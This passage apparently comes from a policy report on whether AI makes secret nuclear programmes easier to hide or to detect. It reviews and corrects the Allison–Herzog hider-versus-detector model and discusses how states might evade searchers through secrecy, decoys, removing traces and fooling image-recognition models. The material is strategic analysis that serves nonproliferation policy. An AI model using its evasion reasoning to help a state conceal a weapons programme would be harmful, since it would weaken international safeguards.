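Governments choose how to pursue a bomb partly by judging whether others could find and stop them. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, describes four strategies. A hedging state develops the technology, often in a legal civilian programme, and puts off the decision to make a weapon. A hiding state works in secret and hopes to reveal its weapon only once it is finished and others can no longer stop it. A sprinting state pursues the bomb openly and as fast as it can. A state in sheltered pursuit relies on a powerful ally for protection.

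Narang, a political scientist at MIT, counts 29 states that made some effort to acquire nuclear capabilities. Nineteen of them tried to build a bomb and ten succeeded, according to MIT News' *How countries go nuclear and why some do not*. Iraq, Libya and Syria tried to hide their programs and were all caught, though Narang says Syria's president came "within weeks of the finish line". He credits only South Africa with hiding successfully. It built weapons in the 1980s and disclosed them in 1993, after dismantling them.

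The United States suspected that South Africa had a nuclear programme but had little concrete information, partly because American intelligence did not watch the southern hemisphere closely. In the timing model, the response time is endless if nobody can confirm a suspicion. Satellites now cover South Africa as well as anywhere else, so a similar programme would probably attract attention sooner, but analysts would still have to work out what was inside the buildings.

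Secrecy also slows a programme down. In IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017), Narang says that hiding "force[s] inefficiencies into the process", which gives other governments time to detect the programme. A state hiding its work has to buy through middlemen, split up its teams and avoid the best suppliers. AI could remove some of these inefficiencies by letting a small, isolated team consult a model on its own computers instead of foreign experts.

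Allison and Herzog use Narang's categories to describe how states might move between strategies. A hedging state may decide it can hide if detection weakens, and a hiding state may start to sprint if it fears exposure. The timing model suggests why. With a hazard of 0.05 and a six-month response, a 36-month secret programme has a 22 percent chance of avoiding timely discovery, so most governments would probably keep hedging. A 12-month programme has a 74 percent chance, which a determined leader might accept.

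If production became quicker than any response, a state would have little need to hide it. Sprinting openly for a bomb has mostly been an option for states that others could not easily stop, such as the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Weaker states could do the same only if their production were extremely fast. A diplomatic response may realistically take six months, but aircraft can reach a known plant within hours of an order. A small state that sprinted openly would be relying on others being unwilling to bomb it.

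A state may rush to finish making its bomb material once its secret programme is exposed, which gives intelligence agencies a reason to keep a discovery quiet until their government is ready to act. The IAEA can't easily do that, because it confirms a suspicion by asking the suspected state for an explanation and a visit. Such a request can stop a programme if it comes a year before the state has its material, but if it comes only two months before, the state may just speed up.

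Deterrence also depends on what a leader expects to lose. Narang said in the MIT interview that leaders who hide often calculate that, if discovered, they will lose the programme but keep power. A high chance of being caught will not deter a leader who thinks like that. Narang sees the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as one of the few tools that have moved a state from hiding back to hedging. While it was in force, Iran limited its programme and applied the Additional Protocol. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021.

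Narang expects more states in the Middle East to hedge, and he lists Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Iran among those that already have. A hedger can do the slowest work legally and openly, including training its engineers and building its first centrifuges. Only the last stage has to be secret, so searchers may have a few months to notice it instead of several years.

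## A formal model of the race and what drives its results

If technology improves for both hiders and searchers, a state's chance of keeping a programme secret depends on which side improves faster. Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of this race and published it in *Risk Analysis* in September 2025. The paper won one of that year's best paper awards from the Society for Risk Analysis. In *CNS AI and Nuclear Proliferation Research Wins Best Paper 2025 Award*, Herzog (2025) calls it one of the first systematic assessments of how AI may change the race.

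Allison and Herzog call their model a heuristic, a simplified picture that helps people think through a problem, and do not offer it as a forecast. Their online version, *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility* (2025), includes the same warning. The model is most useful for finding out which assumptions matter.

### Two scores and the gap between them

The model has two scores. P stands for how much technology helps a state to build a bomb in secret, and D for how well the rest of the world can detect the attempt. P includes help with weapon design, so it is broader than covert production. The difference between the scores is the Relative Advantage Index:

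index = P − D

A positive index favours the hider. Allison and Herzog think detection has a clear lead today, so they start P at 20 and D at 50, which gives an index of −30. The scores have no units, and nobody knows how many points a new satellite or a better AI model would be worth.

P grows along a logistic curve, which rises quickly at first and then levels off:

P = 120 ÷ (1 + 5 × e^(−g × t))

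Here t is the number of years since 2025 and g is the growth rate. The ceiling of 120 stands for physical limits, such as how much material a plant can process. Allison and Herzog try three growth rates:

- **Limited AI** (0.23 a year): AI models level off at about the ability of a good graduate student, and the technologies that help a hider improve as fast as they did from 2000 to 2020.
- **Disruptive AI** (0.33 a year): progress follows Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. This is also close to the 25-month gap between two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o3.
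- **Transformative AI** (1.19 a year): progress matches a claim that some AI capabilities double every seven months.

After three years P would be 34, 42 or 105.

D improves in steps. Without extra investment, it gains 5 points after three years and 4 more after seven, ending at 59. Allison and Herzog compare these upgrades to the introduction of swipe sampling and routine high-resolution satellite images. They also model a "moonshot", a large early investment that adds 12 points after one year, 10 after three and 10 more after six, taking D to 82.

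The index then sets the chance that outsiders detect a secret programme:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × index))

The 0.1 keeps the chance of detection at 10 percent or more, however far ahead the hider gets. The chance is 89 percent when detection leads by 5 points, 55 percent when the scores are level, and 21 percent when the hider leads by 5. The moonshot raises the 0.4 to 0.6, which makes the curve steeper.

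Allison and Herzog chose this curve to match the IAEA's goal of a roughly 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion of material. But that goal applies to material the agency already monitors, not to undeclared plants. The curve also reaches 90 percent at a lead of only about 5 points, so the starting lead of 30 implies that detection today is almost perfect. Syria's nearly finished reactor suggests that this overstates how good detection is.

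### How often states try

The model's last input is the rate at which states start secret programmes. Allison and Herzog use 0.05 a year, or one attempt every twenty years, by giving each of about ten technologically advanced states a 0.5 percent chance of trying in any year. As a check, they count four secret programmes that outsiders have uncovered since 1991. Leaving out Iraq and North Korea, whose programmes began earlier, gives two in 34 years, or about 0.06 a year.

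The check is rough. It omits Libya, which renewed its efforts in 1995, and it treats Iran's programme as new although its centrifuge work began in the 1980s. It also can't include programmes that nobody has found. But doubling the rate doubles all the results, so readers who prefer another rate can adjust them.

In a second version, hiding becomes more tempting as it becomes safer:

attempts per year = 0.05 × (1 + 3 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.1 × (index − 40))))

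This hardly changes the rate while the two sides are close. The rate is 2.5 times its starting value at an index of 40, and it approaches four times its starting value as the hider's lead grows. Allison and Herzog imagine two or three more states deciding to try. They call the numbers plausible but not based on precedent, and accept that alliances, rivalries and domestic politics drive real decisions.

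The model multiplies the rate of attempts at each moment by the chance of escaping detection, then adds up the results over ten years. It doesn't include the time outsiders need to respond. It counts any programme that outsiders detect as a failure for the hider, even if they detect it too late or, as in North Korea, do nothing to stop it.

### The published results

The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years, as Allison and Herzog calculated it.

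| Scenario | Constant attempts | Constant attempts, with moonshot | Attempts rise with opportunity | Attempts rise with opportunity, with moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.17 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| Disruptive AI | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

If the expected number of undetected attempts in the decade is 0.40, the chance of at least one is 33 percent (1 − e^(−0.40)). The chance is 76 percent for an expected number of 1.44 and 59 percent for 0.90.

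A shortcut reproduces most of the results for constant attempts. Because the detection curve is so steep, the hider nearly always fails before P overtakes D and nearly always escapes notice soon afterwards. Each year with the hider clearly ahead therefore adds about 0.045 undetected attempts (0.05 × 0.9). With transformative AI, P overtakes D after 1.07 years, and the remaining 8.93 years of the decade give 0.40 undetected attempts (8.93 × 0.045). With limited AI, P overtakes D after about 6.3 years, which gives 0.17.

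With constant attempts, the result depends almost entirely on when hiding overtakes detection. With disruptive AI, the moonshot delays that point from 4.4 to 7.2 years, which halves the risk. With transformative AI, it delays it from 1.07 to 1.4 years, a gain of only about four months.

The moonshot does more when attempts respond to opportunity, because it keeps the hider's final lead to 38 points instead of 61 and so tempts fewer states to try. At the end of the decade, states make about 0.12 attempts a year instead of 0.18. Searchers don't catch many more programmes.

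### Ceilings that decide the winner

P rises toward 120 in every scenario, while D stops at 59 or 82, so the hider always wins eventually and the growth rate affects only when. Allison and Herzog set P's ceiling at about twice the level that detection reaches, and they describe that ceiling as a stylised stand-in for physical limits. They do not derive it from the uranium, heat or plant size that a real programme would need. D has no ceiling in the model and stops rising because the upgrades stop.

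The most encouraging result has the same problem. With limited AI and a moonshot, the expected number of undetected attempts falls by 98 percent, to 0.003. The article correctly says that detection stays ahead for the decade, but it also says that P never catches up. By its own formula, P reaches 82 after 10.3 years, about four months after the calculation ends. Under the same assumptions over fifteen years, with no further upgrades, this report calculates about 0.21 undetected attempts with the moonshot and 0.40 without it, so the investment would cut the risk by a little under half.

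The growth rates for P are also hard to defend as measures of how fast hiding improves. The transformative rate comes from how fast AI models improve, and it raises P more than fivefold in three years. But doubling a model's ability at scientific reasoning does not double a state's ability to conceal a centrifuge hall. Even under fairly optimistic assumptions about AI and automated manufacturing, the secret programme in the earlier example shortens only from five years to three.

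Nobody can check the model against events either, because nobody knows how to measure P or D. For example, we can't tell whether hiding overtook detection in late October 2026, as the transformative scenario predicts if the model starts on the date the article appeared.

### Letting the searchers use AI as well

A fairer test of the transformative scenario would let AI improve detection too. The rerun below is this report's own calculation, not Allison and Herzog's. It keeps their curve for P, their detection curve with the original slope of 0.4 and their constant rate of attempts. D still starts at 50, but it grows smoothly along a logistic curve instead of in steps:

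D = ceiling ÷ (1 + (ceiling ÷ 50 − 1) × e^(−g × t))

If D has the same growth rate as P and the same ceiling of 120, the expected number of undetected attempts falls from 0.40 to about 0.13. Detection leads throughout, but the lead shrinks as both scores approach the ceiling. By the sixth year the scores are nearly equal, and a secret programme then has a 45 percent chance of going undetected.

The result is very sensitive to D's ceiling. If the ceiling is 20 points higher, at 140, the searchers stay at least 20 points ahead and the expected number is almost zero. If it is 20 points lower, at 100, hiding overtakes detection after about two and a half years and the expected number rises to 0.34.

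Delay matters too. In the late-start rows of this table, D stays at 50 until growth begins.

| How detection improves in the transformative scenario | Expected undetected attempts in ten years |
|---|---|
| Two steps, to 59 (Allison and Herzog) | 0.40 |
| Three larger steps, to 82 (Allison and Herzog) | 0.39 |
| Smooth growth at the limited-AI rate, ceiling 120 | 0.39 |
| Same rate as hiding, ceiling 100 | 0.34 |
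| Same rate as hiding, two years late, ceiling 120 | 0.30 |
| Same rate as hiding, one year late, ceiling 120 | 0.18 |
| Same rate as hiding from the start, ceiling 120 | 0.13 |
| Same rate as hiding from the start, ceiling 140 | almost 0 |

Replacing steps with a smooth curve makes no difference on its own, as the third row shows. For the searchers to stay ahead, detection has to start improving soon and improve about as fast as hiding. A one-year delay uses up nearly all of their starting lead, and with a two-year delay the hider gets well ahead before the searchers catch up.

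The change is even larger if states make more attempts when hiding is easier. They have little reason to rush into secret production when the scores are level, so the expected number stays at about 0.13, compared with the published 1.44 for that version without the moonshot. The article's most alarming number therefore depends on assuming that the hiders get transformative AI and the searchers do not.

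These runs are no more a forecast than the originals, because assuming that detection can reach 120 is as arbitrary as assuming that it stops at 59. The physical limits on magnetic and krypton detection point to a low ceiling for those sensors, but the ceiling for all sources of information combined may be much higher.

### Errors in the article

The article gives the detection formula with opposite signs in equations 2 and 5. Equation 2 wrongly makes detection more likely as the hider pulls ahead. Equation 5 has the right sign and the published results follow it, so the error doesn't affect them. The formula with a chart in the appendix repeats the wrong sign.

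Another mistake affects the policy advice. Allison and Herzog write that raising the detection floor from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the transformative scenarios. In their equations, the chance of escaping detection is proportional to one minus the floor. Raising the floor to 15 percent lowers that factor from 0.90 to 0.85, which cuts the risk by about 6 percent. Halving the risk would require a floor of 55 percent.

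Their own sensitivity test is consistent with the smaller figure, since lowering the floor from 25 to 5 percent raises the risk by only about a quarter. Yet they call the floor one of the two strongest policy levers and the ceiling on P a minor influence, although the ceiling can change the risk by about 40 percent. They suggest raising the floor by sampling more widely for radioactive traces. This may be worth doing, but the model gives little support for making it the top priority.

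The article also contains two smaller errors. The rate of attempts doubles when the hider leads by 33 points, not the 45 stated in the text. The "elasticities" should measure how much the risk changes when the index rises by one point, but the printed values are the percentage differences between each scenario's risk and that of the disruptive scenario, written as decimals, so they add no separate evidence.

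None of this changes the main results, which the shortcut reproduces.

### Why detection might improve slowly

Allison and Herzog assume that AI speeds up only the hiders. They reason that companies earn money by making general-purpose models better at mathematics, coding and science, so a model built for drug discovery or office work also becomes more useful to a weapons programme. No comparable market exists for finding secret enrichment plants. Governments pay for most detectors, which are expensive and made for one purpose.

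They also argue that detection has tended to improve suddenly after a shock. Cold War fears led the United States to develop its first spy satellites, the discovery of Iraq's programme led to the Additional Protocol, and the exposure of the Khan network encouraged agencies to combine trade and shipping data. Between crises, a promising algorithm may go unused for years while an agency validates it, protects commercial secrets and reassures governments that worry about their sovereignty.

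The IAEA's finances fit this account well. *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets aside 171.4 million euros a year for nuclear verification. Member states agreed to keep the agency's total budget at its 2025 level, rejecting a proposal to raise it in line with prices. Meanwhile, the amount of nuclear material under safeguards is at a record high.

That budget pays for inspections, but new tools depend heavily on donations. IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists 17 top priorities that need outside support, including AI tools for analysis, the use of radar and thermal satellite data, and training staff to work with AI. Tracking nuclear trade is on the longer list of needs but not among the 17. The agency has started a programme called SGAi to find uses for AI, but a programme that relies on donations can't easily plan to keep pace with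 the companies.

Caution slows adoption as well. In January 2025 the IAEA brought 30 outside specialists to Vienna to discuss AI. Its report on the meeting, *Emerging Technologies Workshop* (2025), lists limited computing infrastructure, information security and quality checks as particular constraints on safeguards work. The agency keeps some of its information on a network with no outside connection, so analysts can't paste it into a commercial chatbot. The report also rules out letting AI recommend a safeguards conclusion.

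Inspectors can also benefit from AI. The workshop report describes gains in sorting public information and reviewing surveillance footage, and advises starting with small trials instead of waiting for perfect tools. In Europe, inspectors from Euratom, the EU's nuclear safeguards authority, are introducing software that cuts the number of video events they have to review by 98 percent while keeping everything important, according to *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) from the Joint Research Centre, which developed the software. These savings apply only at declared sites.

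### Intelligence agencies have more money and fewer constraints

The argument that detectors are slow is much weaker for national intelligence services. Allison and Herzog include national technical means in D, so the score should reflect what both those services and the IAEA can do.

For fiscal year 2027, the United States requested several hundred times as much for intelligence as the IAEA's verification budget. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) gives 81.9 billion dollars for the national intelligence programme, and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* adds another 50 billion. The share that goes to finding secret nuclear programmes is classified, but even one percent would be several times the IAEA's entire verification budget.

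These agencies are already using AI on a large scale. In testimony to Congress (Bredenkamp 2026, *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture*), the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the US government, described analysts using computer vision to detect objects automatically and asked for money for more AI tools. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reported that Maven, the image analysis system US forces used in the Iran war, helped analysts sort through 40 percent more imagery in a year. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* put the number of active Maven users at over 20,000, four times as many as in March 2024.

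Other services also want to adopt AI quickly. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, wants AI to help its analysts search huge collections of data. Its cybersecurity chief expects jobs that now take days or weeks to go "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, rejects waiting for a "risk-free approach" to new technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). An agency with that attitude will not wait years to use a helpful algorithm.

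When a company releases a better AI model, a rich intelligence service can adopt it about as soon as a state with a secret programme can, and probably has more computers to run it on. The state may also have to wait for a version it can run privately, since using the company's service could give it away. This undermines the assumption that detection must improve in two or three steps a decade.

Maven's fast adoption does not mean that D will grow at the transformative rate. Most published figures on Maven measure activity (users, images and detections). They concern military targets such as vehicles, which are far more common than centrifuge halls and easier to recognise. Fast adoption can also lower accuracy, as the dispute over the strike in Minab shows. Even Maven took time, since the Pentagon started it in 2017 and the NGA took over its work on satellite images only in January 2023, according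 to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

Data collection grows more slowly than analysis. Bredenkamp expects the data reaching the agency to more than triple by fiscal year 2032, which is growth of roughly 20 percent a year or somewhat more. That is much closer to the limited-AI rate than to the transformative one. Better models can get more out of each image for a while, but further gains will eventually require new images.

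Intelligence services probably fall between the stepwise path and the rerun in which detection keeps pace with hiding. The IAEA is closer to the stepwise path. Apart from the few states with large intelligence budgets, nobody else has comparable means of searching.

### What the authors propose

Allison and Herzog recommend heavy early investment in detection if AI helps hiders only moderately. If AI is transformative, they expect detection to give diminishing returns and would rely more on controlling the technology and reducing states' reasons to want a bomb.

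For detection, they propose a Frontier Detection Acceleration Initiative that would bring together governments, technology companies, the IAEA and the organisation that monitors nuclear tests. It could offer prizes and grants, build prototype sensors, and have teams imagine new routes to a bomb so that inspectors can prepare for them. They also want groups of willing states to try new methods before the IAEA adopts them everywhere, and standing technical bodies empowered to update verification rules as technology changes.

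The case for such an initiative is stronger in the rerun than in the original model. In the published transformative scenario, a moonshot reduces the expected number of undetected attempts only from 0.40 to 0.39. But if detectors can use the same AI as hiders, removing a two-year delay reduces that number from 0.30 to 0.13. Much of the delay comes from validation, security rules and a shortage of trained staff, and fixing these would cost far less than a new constellation of satellites. Investment in detection could therefore have the most effect in the transformative scenario, where Allison and Herzog expect it to have the least.

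They also argue that when AI is advancing steeply, bringing an upgrade forward by two years helps more than doubling its size. The equations narrowly support this in the transformative scenario, where moving both baseline upgrades forward by two years delays the hider's lead by about seven weeks, while doubling them achieves nothing because they arrive too late. With disruptive AI, doubling the upgrades reduces the risk more than bringing them forward does, so an agency that doesn't know how fast AI will improve can't rely on either rule.

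They suggest controlling the technology by extending export controls to openly released AI models that people could adapt for weapons work, marking AI output so it can be traced, and building record-keeping into manufacturing machines. These records could help investigators follow up a suspicious purchase. Controls on open models face the problem that He and Degtyarev raised about freely downloadable algorithms.

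Their final proposal is to give states fewer reasons to want a bomb, for example through security guarantees. It is the only proposal whose value does not depend on guesses about P and D. If guarantees halved the underlying rate of attempts, every figure in both tables would halve.

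## Whether gains on the two sides cancel out

In Allison and Herzog's model, hiding and detection each improve at their own pace, and neither side responds to the other's gains. Montgomery thinks such responses are the main reason to expect little change. Governments tighten controls and search harder when bombs become easier to build, and states that want to hide change their methods when detection improves. Whether these reactions cancel out depends on how quickly each side reacts and what tools it has.

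### Four stages and their obstacles

Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages. In diffusion, new users gain access to it. In adoption, they put it into production or widespread use. In integration, they change their existing systems to accommodate it. In stabilisation, other governments try to contain or reverse the spread.

Governments can block diffusion with export controls, cyber security or sabotage. A state that gets the technology anyway may lack the skills, industry or money to adopt it. Integration can fail because a nuclear programme is a large system that is hard to reorganise. One built around an older enrichment process, for example, may struggle to switch to centrifuges. In the last stage, other governments can use arms control and stronger norms. States can also show that their use of a technology is civilian by accepting intrusive monitoring or relying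 on foreign suppliers.

Montgomery calls the result "quasi-homeostasis", a term he takes from the political scientist Robert Jervis. A body in homeostasis sweats when hot and shivers when cold, so its temperature changes little. Governments and would-be nuclear states also react to each other in ways that reduce the overall change, so Montgomery expects AI, 3D printing and remote sensing to have a small net effect over time.

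A good deal of history supports his view. States received sensitive nuclear technology from abroad at least fourteen times between 1958 and 2002, with limited success. He counts even the A.Q. Khan network as a net gain for nonproliferation. Japan, Sweden and Switzerland explored nuclear weapons but went no further, apparently because they lacked a strong enough motive. The gap between the number of states that could build a bomb and the number that have one keeps growing.

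But this history is mostly about how many states have the bomb, not how easily they could hide the work. If few governments want a bomb, the number of nuclear states can stay at nine even while hiding the work becomes much easier. That change would matter only once a government was determined to build a bomb.

The corrections also take time. The Additional Protocol came fifteen years after Iraq began its secret enrichment work, and dozens of states still lack it. A state that can build a plant in two years could finish it before the correction arrives, even if the two sides appear stably balanced over several decades.

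Governments also can't correct a failure until someone notices it, so corrections are better at preventing later secret programmes than the first one. The Gulf War exposed Iraq's programme, and intelligence agencies infiltrated Khan's network. If AI made hiding much more effective, governments might see no reason to tighten controls until a state tested a bomb.

### Which obstacles are a lack of knowledge?

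Allison and Herzog reply that Montgomery's examples come from hardware, whereas general-purpose AI could itself supply the missing know-how. Commercial AI is so widespread that most states probably already have people skilled at using it. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobbyist drone racers became the core of the country's military drone operations.

If they are right, AI could help a state adopt and integrate other technologies, such as centrifuges. But it can do this only where the obstacle is something that better advice or automation can fix. Montgomery names eight obstacles inside a state, which fall roughly into these types:

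| Obstacle | Main type | How much AI could help |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Knowledge | A lot with reasoning, less with manual skills |
| Complexity of the technology | Knowledge | A lot, by finding and diagnosing mistakes |
| Complexity of the whole programme | Knowledge and organisation | Somewhat, with planning and records |
| Weak industrial and educational base | Materials and organisation | Somewhat, but not with missing materials |
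| Limited money, focus and ability to experiment | Organisation | A little |
| Poor governance | Organisation | Hardly at all |
| Lack of home manufacturing | Materials and equipment | Somewhat, if automated tools are available |
| Weak strategic motive | Motive | Not directly |

AI might still affect motive indirectly. Allison and Herzog point out that a state once put off by how hard it is to build a bomb may come to see it as feasible. A government with only a mild interest in nuclear weapons might pay for a small, quick project but not for a decade of work by thousands of people.

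Even if AI removed only the lack of knowledge, the effect could be large. Suppose a state has a 50 percent chance of overcoming its lack of knowledge, and a 70 percent chance of overcoming each of its problems with organisation, materials and motive. If these chances are independent, the state has a 17 percent chance of succeeding (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If AI advice raised the 50 percent chance to 95 percent, the state's chance of succeeding would nearly double, to 33 percent.

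The gain is much smaller if the state already knows nearly enough. If it has a 90 percent chance of overcoming its lack of knowledge, perfect advice would raise its overall chance only from 31 to 34 percent. Kemp's history of centrifuges suggests that most states already know nearly enough to build basic machines. Montgomery's conclusion is therefore more convincing for basic centrifuges than for advanced ones, where knowledge is still scarce.

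Success by a badly run state would be the best evidence against Montgomery's view of organisational obstacles. He cites research finding that regimes built around one leader, apart from military ones, seek nuclear weapons more often than others but succeed less often. If such a regime, with little industry and no foreign supplier, used AI to build a working enrichment plant in two or three years, those obstacles would look much weaker than he believes.

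### The advantages of searching

The argument that AI would make secret plants easier to find starts from unequal resources. A few governments have spy satellites, intercepted communications and huge computing centres, while most states that might build a secret plant have far less of all three.

A hider also has to suppress every trace of the plant, whereas a searcher may need to notice only one. If the plant leaves n independent traces and searchers have a chance p of noticing each,

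chance of noticing at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a secret site leaves ten traces and searchers have a 10 percent chance of noticing each, they have a 65 percent chance of noticing at least one. But a single trace rarely proves much, because many innocent sites leave similar ones. If searchers need three traces before they take a site seriously, they have only a 7 percent chance of noticing enough.

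| Traces the plant leaves | Chance of noticing each | Chance of noticing at least one | Chance of noticing at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 7% |
| 10 | 20% | 89% | 32% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% | 6% |

If AI doubles the chance of noticing each trace, the chance of noticing three rises more than fourfold. In this example, a hider could roughly cancel that increase by removing half of the traces.

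Some traces of secret production are much easier to remove than others. A state can make its own centrifuge parts instead of ordering them abroad, but it still needs tonnes of uranium, a building and people who know what the building is for. The case that AI makes secret production easier to find is strong if these unavoidable traces are enough to identify a plant, but weak if searchers mostly depend on mistakes that a careful state would avoid.

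This case could become much weaker if a defector revealed a plant that had been running for years in a closely watched country, and investigators then found clear signs of it in images and trade records that searchers already had. That would show that better tools and more data had not been enough. Syria's undeclared fuel plant is a partial example, but it made fuel for a reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, long before today's AI.

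### The comparison with hidden missiles

Strategists have a similar argument about existing nuclear weapons. To deter a nuclear attack, a state needs some weapons that would survive one, and many states protect theirs by hiding them in submarines or on trucks that move around. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argued that technology was weakening this protection.

Lieber and Press's policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, describes the enormous difficulty the American-led coalition had in finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991. Since then the United States has gained better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process their data much faster. Lieber and Press think mobile missiles are still hard to find, but harder to hide than ever before.

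Later versions of the argument rely more on AI. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) includes AI among the technologies that are changing how major powers use force. In a podcast by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, the policy researcher Sam Winter-Levy explains that missile launchers suit machine learning because China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives developers plenty of pictures to train a model on. The model could then shrink the area an attacker has to search, perhaps by orders of magnitude.

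Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford enough radar satellites to watch the whole world almost continuously, while its rivals would still pay the old prices for their defences.

In some ways a secret plant should be easier to find than a missile force. An attacker has to find every launcher at about the same time, because a single surviving launcher could be used to retaliate. With a 90 percent chance of finding each of 20 launchers, the attacker has only a 12 percent chance of finding them all (0.9^20). Searchers need to find only one plant, usually have months to do it, and can examine the building with other sensors because it doesn't move.

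But a launcher has a known shape, weight and speed, and a rival knows that it exists, whereas a small centrifuge plant can look like any other workshop, and searchers can't be sure there is one to find.

Constant surveillance is also less useful against a plant than against a vehicle. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that darkness and cloud leave only about 30 percent of hours suitable for ordinary satellite photographs over land, so tracking a vehicle requires radar. A plant stays in place and can be photographed when the cloud clears. Taking a hundred radar images of it a day would add little, because most would show the same roof.

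More frequent images would help detect construction and deliveries, and ordinary cameras can already supply many cheaply. Fetter and Sankaran report that the French SPOT satellites, launched from 1986, cost 200 million dollars to build and could distinguish details about 10 metres across. Planet, an American company, has satellites that cost less than 5 million dollars and show details half a metre across. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* reports that the company's fleet of about 200 satellites can photograph much of the Earth every day.

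The price of radar coverage may have fallen by much less than Pimpale's tenfold saving. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that each extra satellite in a proposed military radar system would cost about 1 billion dollars. Small commercial radar satellites cost 5 to 10 million dollars each, but Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each covers about a hundredth of the area. A hundred of them would cost 500 million to 1 billion dollars, so the same coverage is at best about half the price.

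Two examples from missile forces are closer to the search for a plant. In 2021 independent researchers discovered 320 new missile silos in China (Korda 2026, *Eyes in the Sky*). Silos stay in one place, as a plant does, but they are built outdoors and are easier to recognise. In the 1980s the Soviet Union had a project to put a missile in a vehicle that looked exactly like an ordinary lorry. Fetter and Sankaran think that even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads. A centrifuge plant in an ordinary warehouse is much more like that lorry than like a launcher on parade.

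### How hiders could adapt

The main argument that AI would make hiding easier is that a state could learn what searchers look for and avoid it, even if its technology is no better than theirs.

In 1979, American officials worried that the Soviet Union had obtained secret details of US reconnaissance satellites (Vaynman 2021, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*). Those details would have made it easier to hide weapons from the satellites. Today companies sell satellite images openly, so any government can learn roughly what others can see. Vaynman adds that this could also discourage cheating, because a state can see how little it would be able to hide.

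A state could also use AI to find out which features of a building a detection model responds to. Jingjie He describes satellite monitoring as a game between hiders and seekers in which AI strengthens both sides. Some specialists expect the hiders to gain more. Hava Siegelmann told a 2019 meeting of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that people in the field felt it was much easier to attack image recognition than to defend it. The military analyst Edward Geist thinks AI could become a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

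A hider can study commercial images and public models this way, but not a secret sensor or an informant it doesn't know about. It also may not find out that its concealment has failed. Libya was still ordering centrifuge parts while foreign intelligence services were tracking them from the factory.

Decoys are another cheap option for missile forces. Winter-Levy's co-author, Nikita Lalwani, mentions vehicles that look and move like launchers, and Fetter and Sankaran think a state could set up hundreds of false radio transmitters for each real one. Decoys work here because everyone already knows the missiles exist.

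Decoys would suit most secret nuclear programmes less well. A government that denies having a programme would only draw attention to itself by building things that look like enrichment plants. North Korea would risk less, since its programme is already known. Other states can rely on the false alarms that their thousands of ordinary workshops already produce.

AI can also produce fake satellite images. Vaynman thinks analysts can usually expose them by checking other sources, but this takes time and staff. A delay of a few days could matter a great deal during a military exercise, but it would matter much less in the search for a plant that needs a year to make enough material for a bomb.

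The claim that AI makes secret plants easier to hide would look weak if searchers repeatedly found new plants early, even though states had designed them to escape modern sensors. A long period without discoveries would be hard to interpret, because states might be hiding their plants successfully or nobody might be building any.

### Can searchers keep their lead in AI?

Some developers release their AI models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them privately. The best open models trail the best closed ones by months, while a secret nuclear programme usually takes years. A state could therefore finish its plant with help from an open model better than any the searchers had when the work began.

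When a state wants technical advice, closed models' lead of a few months over open ones does not protect searchers for long. Once an open model can supply the knowledge the state lacks, a better model adds little, and nobody can take back the copies. The lead helps searchers more when states use AI to disguise buildings and searchers use it to recognise them, because a state that has tested a disguise against an open model doesn't know whether a newer closed model would detect it.

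Searchers can also re-examine old evidence when they have a better AI model. A state has to choose its building and buy its equipment at a particular time, and the images and trade records from that time stay in other countries' archives. The state can't change a satellite photograph of the foundations taken before the roof went on.

This advantage shrinks as programmes get faster. If searchers re-examined the archive every six months, they would have five chances to find the 36-month programme from the earlier example in time, but only one to find the 12-month programme.

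Searchers should keep their lead in other resources longer than their lead in AI models. A state can download a model, but it can't get satellites, a network of informants or its neighbours' trade records that way. Pimpale's argument about unequal AI may therefore apply better to secret plants than to missiles, because the gap between the United States and a small state is much wider than the gap between the United States and China.

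But his argument also depends on what each side has to pay to cancel the other's gains, which he calls the cost-exchange ratio. If a missile costs 1 million dollars and the interceptor that stops it costs 10 million, the defender loses the race. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to 100,000 dollars, the defender can win. This argument is harder to apply to hiding from satellites, because an ordinary roof is cheap and blocks the view however little the satellites cost. Cheap surveillance would do more to expose the things a state has to move, such as uranium and equipment.

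The IAEA may not share the intelligence services' lead in AI. To analyze the information on its isolated network, it may have to rely on the same open models as the states it inspects.

### When better monitoring makes states refuse inspection

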